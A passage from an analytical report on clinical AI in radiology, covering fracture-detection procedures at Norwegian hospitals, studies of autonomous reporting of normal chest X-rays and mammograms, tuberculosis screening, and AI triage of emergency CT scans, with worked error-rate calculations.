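The procedure also warns radiographers that BoneView can miss obvious fractures and fractures around artificial joints, and can mistake old fractures for new ones. Radiographers must assess the images carefully themselves before they send anyone on. If the software is down, staff return to the patient route they used without AI. This suggests that a radiographer's own assessment would not normally be enough to send a patient home without the AI's result.

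At Vestfold, most patients with a doubtful result go to the injury clinic between 08:00 and 21:00 but go home between 21:00 and 08:00. In effect, Vestfold raises the operating threshold from 50% to 90% every night. At Vestre Viken, about 7% of results are doubtful, and at Bærum, 44 of the 77 false positives (57%) were doubtful results. If 7% of Bærum's results were also doubtful, about 74 patients had one, and about 30 of those patients had a real injury. This rough estimate suggests that about four in ten of the patients Vestfold sends home with a doubtful result at night may have an injury.

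The written exceptions apply to negative results. If they are read literally, a child with a doubtful elbow X-ray at 22:00 would go home, while a child with a negative one would stay. Staff presumably do not follow the text that closely, but correcting it would be safer.

Vestfold has a clear procedure for misses. Radiologists read the X-rays as soon as they can, taking doubtful ones first. When they find a fracture that BoneView missed, they tell a nurse at the injury clinic, who phones the patient and arranges a visit. They also add the case to a list of false positives and false negatives that three named staff members check regularly. If Vestfold published the totals from that list, it would supply much of the information missing from Vestre Viken.

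Bergen's rules cover a mobile X-ray service, used for example in nursing homes, where BoneView was due to start in August 2026. Under Helse Bergen's *Arbeidsflyt for bruk av Boneview KI beslutningsstøtte for skjelettundersøkelser ved mobil røntgentjeneste*, the radiographer passes the result to the treating doctor, who decides what to do with it. This is closer to ordinary decision support, because that doctor is responsible for the patient. If the patient needs hospital treatment, a hospital doctor looks at the images before it begins.

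A patient with a negative result has less protection. The radiologist reads the X-ray afterwards, often the same day but sometimes a few days later, so a miss can go uncorrected for longer than in Vestfold. Most of the patients are also old, and Severinsen and colleagues list older adults among the groups whose X-rays BoneView reads less reliably. But nursing home residents have staff around them who can notice if they still cannot stand.

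### Does AI reduce next-day recalls?

Two studies from 2026 measured what happens when a doctor uses the AI at night and a radiologist reviews the X-ray in the morning.

Albano, Vignati and colleagues (2026), in *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs*, studied an orthopaedic hospital in Milan that has no radiologist at night. An orthopaedic surgeon examines the patient, reads the X-ray and decides on treatment. If the radiologist disagrees in the morning, the two doctors record the case in a register and can call the patient back. The researchers compared the five months before the surgeons had the AI software BoneView with the first five months with it.

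The hospital recalled 31 of 13,813 patients (0.22%) before and 27 of 14,842 (0.18%) after. Recalls for missed fractures fell from 16 to 13. The radiologist's review changed the treatment of nine patients before and seven after, or about one in 1,800 over the whole period. The surgeons had already planned any operation these patients needed. Chance could easily explain the small improvements. With recalls this rare, a study would need roughly 180,000 patients in each period to confirm a difference of that size in the recall rate.

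The design has other weaknesses. The two periods fell in different seasons, when people injure themselves in different ways. In the second period the radiologists could see BoneView's markings, so they may have noticed more of the surgeons' errors or overlooked the same fractures as the software. The surgeons were also specialists at a referral hospital, so the software had little room to improve their readings.

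Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design in *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*. In a children's emergency department in Leipzig, they switched Milvue's fracture AI on and off on alternating days, between 16:30 and 07:30. Junior doctors with three months to four years of experience read the X-rays and treated the children. At least two paediatric radiologists reviewed every case the next day.

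The doctors' diagnoses needed correction in 35 of 405 children without the AI (8.6%) and in 15 of 262 with it (5.7%). Treatment changed for eight children (2.0%) without the AI and for one (0.4%) with it. These results are promising, but neither difference was statistically significant. The confidence interval for corrections runs from a 63% reduction to a 19% increase. The AI did not shorten the children's stay, and the doctors called their seniors about as often with it as without it. Deffaa and colleagues doubt that a larger trial at such a hospital would be worth the effort.

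The groups were unequal because technical faults kept the AI off on about 16 days, and the researchers counted those days as days without AI. Only 44% of eligible children took part.

The correction rate in Leipzig without AI was nearly 40 times the recall rate in Milan. Junior doctors and children's bones explain part of the difference, as do the different counting methods. The Leipzig figure includes every diagnosis that radiologists corrected at their routine daily conference, while the Milan figure includes only what staff entered in a register. As with the trainees' discrepancy rates, neither figure can be used directly as a benchmark for Vestre Viken.

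In both studies, a doctor also examined every patient before deciding on treatment. A doctor who presses on a wrist and finds pain where a fracture is likely can keep the patient even if the software's result is negative. The studies therefore provide little evidence about patients who leave on a negative result without seeing a doctor after the X-ray. To learn about them, researchers would have to compare their recalls and changes of treatment with those of similar patients who had seen a doctor.

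### A fracture missed at 22:00

Suppose a woman twists her ankle and an out-of-hours doctor refers her for an X-ray at Vestfold. The radiographer takes it at 22:00. Three minutes later BoneView returns a negative result, the radiographer sees nothing wrong either, and the woman goes home with the leaflet. At 09:00 the next morning a radiologist finds a thin crack in the outer ankle bone, with the pieces still in place. A nurse phones her, and by noon she has a supportive boot.

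The error went uncorrected for 11 hours. She has had a painful night and a second trip to hospital, but the fracture will probably heal as well as it would have if she had been given a boot at midnight. Under the old system, she might have spent some of those hours in a waiting room. If this had happened on a Friday and the hospital read its X-rays on the next working day, the error would have lasted 59 hours, and she might have gone back to work on the broken ankle.

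NICE, the body that assesses medical technologies for England's health service, recognises that patients risk further injury between the first decision in the emergency department and the radiologist's report. The risk depends mainly on what the patient does in the meantime and whether the broken bone can shift. A patient told that nothing is broken is likely to put weight on the injured leg. If the hip or the top of the shin bone is cracked, this can push the pieces apart, so that a patient who needed a small operation or none now needs a larger one. BoneView also missed the most fractures in the knee and lower leg at Bærum.

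In children, a displaced fracture just above the elbow can press on the artery or nerves that supply the hand, and a delay of hours can then cause lasting damage. Vestfold sensibly requires children with a possible elbow fracture to see staff even after a negative result, and this rule should also cover doubtful results at night. Most cracked fingers, toes and wrists can wait until morning, although the one potentially harmful miss at Bærum was in a finger.

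A scaphoid fracture can fail to heal if the patient goes without a cast for weeks, but one night makes little difference. A fresh fracture often does not show on the X-ray, though, so the radiologist may miss it in the morning too. A torn tendon in the hand may not show at all. The nurse would have no reason to phone these patients, so somebody has to examine them before they leave.

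## Can AI report normal scans that no radiologist reads?

Radiologists at Vestre Viken saved no reading time because they still read every X-ray. To save time, a hospital can let the AI report the scans it rates most likely to be normal and send the rest to a radiologist. This autonomous reporting suits places where most scans are normal, such as screening programmes and health checks for work. It also removes the safeguard Vestre Viken relies on, because no radiologist reads those scans the next morning to catch what the AI missed.

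### How the software picks out normal scans

Oxipit's ChestLink was the first product with European authorisation to report normal chest X-rays that no radiologist reads. It received its CE mark in March 2022 (Morton, 2023, *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*). The Swedish medical imaging company Sectra announced in April 2026 that it had bought Oxipit and would develop ChestLink further (Sectra, 2026).

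The software analyses front and side chest X-rays of adults, but does not compare them with the patient's earlier X-rays. It can detect 75 findings, according to Sectra's current product description, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. If it classes a scan as normal with high confidence, it issues a normal report and the scan never enters the radiologists' queue. All other scans go into the queue, including those of healthy people that the software cannot class as normal with enough confidence.

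Reporting only normal scans is much simpler than reporting everything, because a normal report does not have to describe a tumour or advise the doctor what to do about it. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands began working with Oxipit in 2018 on complete reports written by AI. According to Oxipit's case study of the hospital, these proved premature because it was hard to give the software the clinical context it needed, so the partners turned to sorting scans into normal and abnormal.

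The two possible errors also have very different consequences. A radiologist at Leiden spends three or four minutes on a normal scan that the AI holds back, but if the AI clears an abnormal scan, the error may go unnoticed until the patient's symptoms get worse. The manufacturer therefore sets the operating threshold very low, so the software clears only a minority of normal scans.

### A worked example from Denmark

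Plesner, Müller and colleagues ran ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients, taken at four Copenhagen-area hospitals in January 2020 (*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, 2023). Chest radiologists who could not see the AI's results judged 1,100 of the scans abnormal and 429 normal.

| | AI reports as normal | AI leaves to a radiologist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scans | 10 | 1,090 | 1,100 |
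| Normal scans | 120 | 309 | 429 |
| Total | 130 | 1,399 | 1,529 |

The AI's sensitivity was 1,090/1,100, or 99.1%, so it missed 10 abnormal scans. Its specificity was 120/429, or 28.0%.

Plesner and colleagues calculated that the AI could report 7.8% of scans by dividing its 120 correct reports by all 1,529 scans. In use, the AI would also have reported the 10 scans it got wrong, so radiologists would have skipped 130 scans, or 8.5%. If every scan takes equally long to read, that saves them about one working day in twelve.

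Ten of the 130 "normal" reports were wrong, which gives a negative predictive value of 92.3%. This is low for software with a sensitivity above 99% because nearly three-quarters of these patients had an abnormal scan. *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes some of the ten. The only critical miss was a faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness, which showed up on a CT scan five hours later. The other nine misses were minor findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine.

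The radiologist who originally reported the man's X-ray had also called it normal, as had those who reported the four minor cases shown in the press release. Using the AI would therefore not have left these five patients worse off. But one critical miss among 130 cleared scans is too little data to estimate how often such misses occur. The true rate could be anywhere between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 24.

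The AI had a sensitivity of 99.1% for any abnormality and 99.8% for critical ones, compared with 72.3% and 93.5% for the radiologists' original reports. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* says the researchers warn against treating this as a contest. The radiologists correctly identified 91.8% of the normal scans, over three times the AI's share. A radiologist who refused to call a scan normal at the slightest doubt would also miss very little, but would be of little use to the emergency department.

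The software cleared a larger share of scans where patients were healthier. It could correctly report 11.6% of the X-rays of outpatients, but only 6.2% in the group that included emergency patients. This arrangement may help a clinic with a backlog much more than a hospital at night, when most patients are emergencies.

### What counts as normal?

The AI's error count in the Danish study depends on the definition of normal. The chest radiologists sorted the scans into four groups: critical, otherwise remarkable, unremarkable and normal. "Unremarkable" scans had an abnormality of no clinical importance. If these scans count as abnormal, 10 of the AI's 130 reports were wrong, and its negative predictive value was 92.3%. Counting them as normal leaves one error, the pneumonia, and raises the value to 99.2%.

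Of the radiologists' 299 misses, 190 were unremarkable findings, which these hospitals do not routinely report. The researchers therefore think their study probably underestimated the radiologists' sensitivity.

The case for a strict definition of normal is that a harmless finding and a serious one can look alike. In a later Danish study, a 67-year-old woman had a tumour that resembled a pleural plaque, a usually harmless thickening of the lining around the lung. The radiologist mentioned it and sent her for a CT scan, but the AI classified her X-ray as normal at one of the thresholds the researchers tested. If a hospital lets software treat plaques as normal, it relies on the software to distinguish them from tumours. Software without access to earlier X-rays also cannot determine whether a mark is old or new.

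On the other hand, a strict definition of normal limits how much work the AI can take over. The median age of patients in the 2023 study was 69, and few people of that age have a flawless chest X-ray. Even perfect software could have reported only 28% of those scans as having no abnormality. Referring doctors mostly want to know whether they need to act, and a finding such as a worn spine rarely affects that decision.

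The looser definition seems better for that purpose, provided that manufacturers disclose which findings they treat as harmless, as Nash and colleagues want. Hospitals could then check whether their own radiologists agree.

### What a looser threshold gains and costs

Plesner's group used the looser definition in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). They tested a different commercial AI tool on X-rays of 1,961 patients, again from four Danish hospitals in January 2020, so some patients may appear in both studies. The radiologists judged 1,231 scans remarkable and 730 unremarkable, including the completely normal ones.

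The tool scored each scan on how likely it was to be remarkable, so the researchers could compare thresholds. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* reports the sensitivity and specificity at three thresholds. The approximate counts in the table are calculated from those percentages.

| Sensitivity | Remarkable scans missed, of 1,231 | Unremarkable scans cleared, of 730 | All scans the AI would report |
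|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 179 (24.5%) | 180 (9%) |
| 99.0% | 12 | 344 (47.1%) | 356 (18%) |
| 98.0% | 25 | 385 (52.7%) | 410 (21%) |

Moving from the first row to the second doubles the number of scans that radiologists can skip. The AI correctly clears 165 more scans and misses 11 more, or 15 clearances per miss. The trade-off is much worse at the next step, which adds 41 correct clearances and 13 misses, or about three clearances per miss. At Leiden's reading speed, that step would save radiologists about ten minutes for each extra miss. Many of these misses would do no harm, but ten minutes is little time to save in exchange for a harmful one.

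Louis Plesner, who led both studies, takes a more favourable view of the loosest setting, a sensitivity of 98%. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), he says that at this setting the AI could report more than 20% of all the X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than the radiologists' own reports contained. Those reports had classed 158 of the 1,231 remarkable scans as unremarkable. A 98% setting therefore compares well with current practice, but a 99% setting keeps most of the savings and halves the misses. Leiden has been modelling the same choice on its own past scans.

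### Are the AI's misses worse than a radiologist's?

Two readers can miss the same number of scans but do very different amounts of harm, so the Danish researchers compared how serious the misses were. They set the AI's threshold so that it missed 158 remarkable scans, as many as the radiologists' reports had. A chest radiologist then graded each miss without knowing whether the AI or a radiologist had made it. A miss counted as critical if the grader would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked that the doctor already knew, or stated explicitly in the report that the patient needed follow-up imaging.

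The AI had about twice as many critical misses as the radiologists. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* reports rates of 2.2% of remarkable scans for the AI (roughly 27 scans) and 1.1% for the radiologists (roughly 14). Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists considering the patient's situation when they interpret a scan, which the AI does not do. For example, a radiologist who knows that a patient has a new central line will check where its tip lies.

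The AI therefore has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to be equally safe. In this study, it needed a sensitivity of about 95.4% to match the radiologists' rate of critical misses, according to Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*. The radiologists reached that rate with a sensitivity of 87.2%. The AI's sensitivity is well above 95.4% at all three thresholds in the table, but a hospital that set it to match its radiologists' sensitivity would have made patients less safe.

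A strict threshold does not prevent every serious miss. The AI missed a barely visible rib fracture in a 49-year-old woman at all three thresholds, and so did the radiologist. The severity grades depend on one person's judgement, and the researchers used the tool outside its authorised purpose. Plesner wants a hospital to test one of the thresholds in live patient care before others adopt the method widely.

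### A year at five NHS hospitals

Both Danish studies used old scans. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the Annalise CXR Enterprise software on scans as they arrived, over 12 months at five British National Health Service (NHS) hospital sites. The trial was silent, meaning that the AI's results did not affect anyone's care. The software classified 12,422 of 63,083 chest X-rays (20%) as normal, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 35%.

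The researchers used software to classify the radiologists' reports as normal or abnormal, then compared these classifications with the AI's. Based on the published percentages, about 750 scans that the AI called normal had reports that the software classified as abnormal. The software had misclassified 412 of these reports, which leaves roughly 340 real disagreements. Experts judged 31 of them to be clinically significant misses by the AI, most involving findings that were faint or lay behind other structures.

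For a patient whose X-ray the AI has reported as normal, the risk of a significant miss is 31 in 12,422, or one in 400. Storey and colleagues give a rate of 0.05% because they divide the 31 misses by all 63,083 scans, most of which would have gone to a radiologist anyway.

A rate of one in 400 would mean many misses across a health service. NHS hospitals in England took about 663,000 chest X-rays in January 2023, according to *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*. If all of them had used this software in the same way, it would have made about 330 significant misses that month. Most would be new errors, because the trial identified misses by looking for abnormalities that a human had reported and the AI had not.

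Delay also causes harm. Only 22% to 26% of those X-rays had a report on the same day, and many patients wait weeks. If radiologists skipped a fifth of the scans, they would find tumours in the other patients sooner. Nobody has measured whether that gain would outweigh the harm from missed findings.

Storey and colleagues propose a more cautious use, in which scans that the AI classifies as normal go to the back of the queue but a radiologist still reads them. This use fits the software's authorisation. The maker's announcement, *Annalise Enterprise CXR granted CE Mark under MDR class IIb*, describes the software as decision support, and UK rules currently prohibit reports that no qualified person has read.

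University Hospital Birmingham tested ChestLink on 82,761 past chest X-rays, and the software cleared about 10,000 of them, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. The original reports had mentioned an abnormality in 426 of the cleared scans, and 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant. That is about 15 per 10,000 cleared scans, compared with 25 in the silent trial. The two teams may have defined "significant" differently, so the difference is weak evidence of which software is better.

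In a later interview with Oxipit, Aditya Kale, who led the Birmingham study, described a larger set of 140,000 scans from 2018, for which ChestLink could have handled 10.5% of the reporting workload. Kale still thought full live use might be "a step too far" and wanted the software to run in the background first.

### Where most people are healthy

Results are very different when most of the people having X-rays are well. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and found that the share of scans cleared ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. The range should start lower, because the AI in the 2023 Danish study cleared only 8.5% of all scans. The review lists 28% for that study, which is the share of normal scans that the AI cleared.

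Three of the studies each included more than half a million scans. The table gives their results, and its last column is calculated from the counts in the review.

| People examined | Scans | Share cleared | Sensitivity | Abnormal scans per 10,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 96.2% | 8 |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 66.7% | 10 |
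| Preventive check-ups, Russia | 575,549 | 54.8% | 99.9% | 9 |

The last column is nearly the same in all three studies, although the Indian software missed a third of the abnormal scans (1,011 of 3,033). It still looks safe because only 3 people in 1,000 had an abnormal scan.

The Russian result needs caution for a different reason. The study reported no false alarms in 315,201 normal scans. It also classed 45% of the people as abnormal, while the review gives the usual figure for chest X-rays as 1% to 20%. The number of correctly detected abnormal scans equals the number that the AI did not clear. The researchers seem to have counted every scan that the AI did not clear as abnormal, in which case a clinic can learn very little from the 99.9%. Yuriy Vasilev is the lead author of both this study and the review, which relies on the study in concluding that such systems are ready for clinical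 practice.

### Where ChestLink is in use

The clearest example in practice is Šeškinės Poliklinika, a public clinic in Lithuania that serves more than 85,000 patients. It uses ChestLink for the chest X-rays that people need for a job or a licence. According to Oxipit's *Case study embracing AI for efficient chest X-ray reporting and quality assurance*, the software reports about 80% of these, and the examining doctor can proceed without waiting for a radiologist. Most of these people have no symptoms, so a missed abnormality does less harm than in an emergency department, but they also have no particular reason to come back for another check.

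Yet according to the same case study, Lithuanian reimbursement rules still require a radiologist to sign every report. The study does not specify whether the radiologist looks at the image before signing. If the radiologist does, the clinic practises delayed full review; otherwise, the signature is a formality and the reporting is autonomous in practice.

Kaunas city polyclinic, also in Lithuania, introduced ChestLink for occupational health checks in 2022. Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* reports that people with a normal result could leave immediately, and that the software could handle 26% of all chest X-rays there. Both accounts come from the supplier, and neither gives the number of misses.

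Other customers have not let the software report autonomously. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes a plan for new sites that starts with a test on past scans. Several early sites then ran ChestLink under supervision, treating its reports as preliminary. The company expected the first fully autonomous use in early 2023. Leiden tested the software on about 20,000 X-rays and found that it could clear 15% to 20% of them, but has not let it report alone because the hospital understands the law to require a doctor's validation. A medical centre in Cyprus chose Oxipit in March 2026 for "semi-autonomous" reports, which the AI drafts for the radiologist (Oxipit, 2026).

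*Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a scheme that began at a clinic in Singapore in January 2025. When the AI classifies an X-ray as normal, the clinic doctor can look at it and act immediately, and a radiologist's report follows by the next day. The scheme keeps much of the speed of reporting without a radiologist. It saves radiologists no work, but an error lasts a day at most if the radiologist notices it. That seems a sensible choice for a clinic with 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month.

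### Breast screening

Breast screening looks well suited to autonomous reporting. Its purpose is essentially to determine whether a woman may have cancer, so there is less room for dispute over what counts as normal. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, although around 97% are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that makes screening software.

In September 2026 Vara obtained the first CE certificate for AI that reports screening mammograms without a radiologist. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, the software may report examinations that it classes as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read each of the others. The certificate covers only organised screening, in which a programme invites women without symptoms, so a woman with a lump in her breast still needs a radiologist.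 The certificate also depends on monitoring software that can return a site to having radiologists read every examination.

The words "at least one" matter because most European programmes now use two readers. A programme could go from two readers to none for clearly normal mammograms and from two to one for the rest. Any evaluation should measure these changes separately.

Vara bases its case partly on PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023, which The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* summarises. Radiologists used the AI for 260,739 of the women and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, a substantial improvement on the 5.7 per 1,000 found among the others. They also called slightly fewer women back for further tests. However, the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have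 differed in other ways.

But PRAIM tested double reading with AI support, and the certificate is for reporting without a radiologist. The study shows that radiologists may find more cancers with this software, but not what happens to women whose mammograms no radiologist reads.

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have cancer, and lets the AI report half of the mammograms. If the AI misses 2% of the 600 cancers, 12 women with cancer receive a normal result. If two radiologists would have found ten of those cancers, the programme has made screening worse for ten women. If the tumours were too faint for anyone to see, using the AI did not change the women's results. To find out how many cancers radiologists would have caught, researchers would have to ask them to read mammograms the AI would have cleared, count the cancers they find, and follow the women until their next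 screening.

No screening programme is publicly known to have switched the function on by early December 2026. Vara wrote that programmes would not adopt it "tomorrow", and many would first have to change their national guidelines. The company expects the certificate to make larger studies possible, and this is probably the certificate's main value for now.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, proposed in 2026 that radiologists should look only at the mammograms that AI flags as abnormal, citing "major savings". In Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*, the San Diego radiologist Mohammed Suhail replied that reading by AI alone would immediately harm and kill patients. PRAIM supports neither position, because radiologists read the mammograms in both of its groups.

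### Tuberculosis where radiologists are scarce

The World Health Organization (WHO), in its 2021 tuberculosis screening guidelines, allows software to replace human readers of digital chest X-rays for people aged 15 or over. This recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence, but it goes further than most health authorities have gone for other diseases.

Such evidence is accepted because the alternative is often no reading at all. In a district without a radiologist, a screening team can test everyone's sputum, which is expensive, or test only people who cough, which misses those without symptoms. An X-ray that software reads on the spot can narrow down who needs the test.

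If software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% screens 1,000 people, ten of whom have tuberculosis, it flags nine of the ten and 297 of the others. The team then tests 306 people's sputum instead of 1,000 and misses one case. A sensitivity of 90% would be far too low for a Danish hospital that has radiologists, but it is a large improvement for a district that would otherwise miss half of its cases. A false alarm also does less harm than in many other settings, because the sputum test can correct it before treatment starts.

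A "normal" result also has a narrower meaning in tuberculosis screening. Software that checks only for tuberculosis may clear a person with lung cancer, who may then leave believing that their lungs are healthy. Old scars from an earlier infection can also cause the software to flag someone who does not have active tuberculosis. Programmes should tell people what their X-ray was and was not checked for.

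Warren Gefter, a former head of chest radiology at the University of Pennsylvania, argued against fully autonomous reading in a debate in December 2025. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Gefter still thinks its benefits clearly outweigh its risks in poor areas with a lot of tuberculosis.

### The Jha–Gefter debate

That debate took place at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. Gefter's opponent was Saurabh Jha, also a chest radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, who argued that doctors no longer use a chest X-ray to make a diagnosis. He considers it one data point among many, like a white blood cell count, and says no pathologist recounts the cells after the machine has counted them. For portable X-rays, Jha would have the AI report only whether tubes and lines have moved, whether the lungs contain more or less air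 than before, and whether a lung has collapsed. Radiologists would do quality control.

Gefter replied that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough. Some invent findings, such as an artificial hip on a chest X-ray, or refer to earlier scans that do not exist. Autonomous use would also need continuous, real-time detection of drift, and Gefter said no reliable methods for this exist.

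Gefter and Jha disagree less about clearing normal scans than the format of the debate suggests. Gefter accepts that AI does well at narrow tasks, including identifying normal chest X-rays. He would let the AI handle the findings it can identify with certainty and pass the others to a radiologist, which is close to how ChestLink works. Jha also wants a radiologist involved, but not for every X-ray.

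Much of the evidence in the debate also concerned a different kind of software, models that write free-text reports. Eun Kyoung Hong of Stanford, who judged the debate, estimates that 15% to 20% of AI-generated reports contain an unsupported statement. In Hong's comparison of four models, reported in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, the rate ranged from 5% to 55%. A classifier that can only issue a standard normal report can still miss a tumour, but it cannot report an artificial hip that isn't there.

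Hong concluded that AI is a strong co-pilot but "a weak soloist". In an informal poll by the society's conference newspaper, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha. The question was about fully autonomous interpretation, so the poll did not measure how many respondents would let AI report only the clearest normal scans.

Jha's comparison with a blood count works better for some X-rays than for others. A patient in intensive care may have a portable X-ray every day, and a doctor at the bedside will notice if the report does not fit the patient's condition. But an outpatient with a cough may have a single X-ray that determines whether any further test follows. Annemiek Snoeckx of Antwerp University Hospital predicted at the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026 that chest X-rays will increasingly be used to select patients for CT, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does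 AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?*. An X-ray used this way is no longer the final diagnosis, as Jha argues, but a patient with a wrong "normal" report may never get the CT scan that would have found a tumour.

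## Can AI give the first reading of an emergency CT scan at night?

A 68-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department at 2:17 a.m. with severe abdominal pain and has a CT scan. The radiologist is covering three hospitals from home and cannot read her scan until 4 a.m. At 2:18, AI software gives the emergency doctor a preliminary reading of acute diverticulitis, an infection of small pouches in the bowel wall, with a small, contained perforation and no large collection of fluid. It recommends antibiotics and a surgeon's opinion. The doctor starts treatment at once, and at 7 a.m. a radiologist confirms the findings and signs the final report.

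Pranav Rajpurkar and Samir Rajpurkar invented this patient for an essay that Pew Charitable Trusts published in 2025. They founded a2z Radiology AI, which makes software for CT scans, so they stand to gain if hospitals adopt what they describe. The arrangement, which they call "semi-autonomy", is a form of delayed full review. They concede that no system in practice can yet read the full range of scans as well as a radiologist.

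In the essay's example, using AI delays the radiologist's reading of the woman's scan from four o'clock to seven. She gets a first answer an hour and 42 minutes sooner but an expert's answer three hours later. She benefits if the AI is right, but if it overlooks a perforation that the radiologist would have seen at four, she is worse off than without it. A hospital could avoid the delay by using the AI and keeping the four o'clock reading.

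### Why CT is harder than a suspected fracture

An X-ray of an injured wrist is mostly read to answer one question, but a CT scan of the abdomen shows the liver, kidneys, bowel, major blood vessels and more, and pain there has dozens of possible causes. Human readers find these scans difficult too. *RADAR*, a 2026 benchmark for checking corrections to CT reports, cites research in which 2.6% of emergency readings had a discrepancy serious enough that the doctor had to be notified, and it lists abdominal CT with contrast dye among the scans most often involved.

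Doctors often need more than the name of the disease to choose a treatment. The woman's doctor needs to know whether her bowel has perforated, whether any leak is contained and whether an abscess has formed. In a variant of the story, a surgical resident gives antibiotics instead of operating, partly because the AI reports no large fluid collection. Software used this way has to rule findings out reliably as well as detect them.

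Some of the most dangerous conditions are rare. A small hospital may see only a few patients a year whose bowel has lost its blood supply, so it could not measure from its own scans how often the software misses this condition.

Radiologists also compare a scan with earlier ones, for example to see whether an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, has grown. The comparison may matter less in an emergency than it seems, since the German remote readers did about as well without earlier scans. Findings that nobody asked about, such as a small kidney tumour, can usually wait until seven, but the radiologist then has to read the whole scan, not just check whether the AI was right about the diverticulitis.

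### What the doctor has before a radiologist looks

Triage software is already in use. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a2z-Unified-Triage for seven findings on abdominal CT. The clearance document, which Innolitics republishes, lists an inflamed gallbladder, an inflamed pancreas, diverticulitis, a blocked small bowel, a kidney swollen with urine, an unruptured aortic aneurysm, and free air, which is gas outside the bowel and often means a perforation. By December 2026, a2z Radiology AI had three cleared devices covering 26 findings. The American imaging chain SimonMed had begun running them on live scans, but at outpatient centres rather than in emergency departments.

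In January, the FDA (2026) cleared a similar system from Aidoc, an Israeli company, for 11 conditions, including appendicitis, abscesses and loss of blood supply to the bowel. Aidoc (2026) offers it with detection of three conditions cleared earlier. Another FDA clearance covers collapsed lungs, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysms and shoulder injuries.

Other software drafts the whole report. Aidoc's First Read does this for CT and chest X-rays, but it is investigational, and Aidoc states that the FDA has not cleared it. In the European Union, a2z-Drafter has a CE mark for drafting reports on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. It can detect 182 findings, but the interpreting doctor must still review the whole scan independently.

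AI already drafts radiology reports on a large scale. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* states that the company's investigational models had drafted reports for nearly eight million examinations by 22 October 2026, an average of more than 37,000 a day. Radiologists review, edit and sign the drafts under a research protocol.

Some remote reading companies also build their service around drafts. At Natoe AI (2026), a draft is ready when the radiologist opens the scan, and nothing goes to the referring doctor until the radiologist signs it. This may make night cover faster, but a radiologist still gives the first reading.

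| Product | Output | What the emergency doctor has before a radiologist looks |
|---|---|---|
| Triage software (a2z-Unified-Triage, Aidoc's CT triage) | Flags for listed conditions | At most, a notification that the scan may show one of them |
| Drafting software (First Read, a2z-Drafter) | A draft of the whole report | Nothing, because the draft goes to the radiologist |
| Remote reading with AI drafts (Natoe AI) | A report signed by a radiologist | Nothing |

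None of these products would give the woman's doctor the reading in the essay. The woman arrives only a minute before the reading, which leaves no time for the scan, but an answer within about a minute of the scan is realistic. On average, a2z-Unified-Triage takes 58 seconds and Aidoc's system takes 45. The content of the reading is unrealistic because the a2z software only returns a yes or no for each of its seven findings and points to an image that may show the finding. It could flag diverticulitis and perhaps free air, but it would not describe the perforation as contained or rule out an abscess.

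Triage software could still help her. The radiologist in the essay is awake and working through a queue, so flagging her scan at 2:18 could move it to the front and get it read well before four. That would provide much of the benefit without anyone treating her based on the AI's reading alone.

### What a flag means

Aidoc's software sends preview images captioned "Not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only". Under both companies' clearances, clinicians who receive a notification are responsible for viewing the full images. An emergency doctor can therefore treat a flag as a reason to phone the radiologist at home, examine the patient again or warn the surgeon, but not as a diagnosis.

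How often a flag is right depends on how common the condition is. About half of the scans in Aidoc's test of each condition were positive, compared with 11% to 17% in a2z's test. Most of these conditions are much rarer in an ordinary night's scans. The table applies each product's test results at its balanced operating threshold to 1,000 scans. The number of patients with each condition is invented.

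| Condition | Patients who have it | Flagged correctly | Missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis (a2z) | 50 | 49 | 1 | 30 | 62% |
| Blocked small bowel (a2z) | 30 | 27 | 3 | 18 | 60% |
| Free air (a2z) | 10 | 9 | 1 | 113 | 7% |
| Loss of blood supply to the bowel, or gas in its wall (Aidoc) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 37 | 12% |

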